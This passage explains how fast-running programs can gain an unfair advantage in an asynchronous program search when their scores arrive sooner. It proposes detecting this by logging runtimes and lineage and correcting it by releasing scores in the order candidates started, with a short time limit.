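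Developers could check for the bias by recording each candidate's running time, its parents and when its score arrived. If families of fast programs went through many more generations even though they hadn't scored better at the start, developers could rerun the search and release scores in the order in which the candidates started. Workers could keep running new candidates while scores were held, so little computing time would be wasted. However, one hanging program would delay the scores of all candidates started after it until it timed out, so this method also needs a reasonably short time limit.
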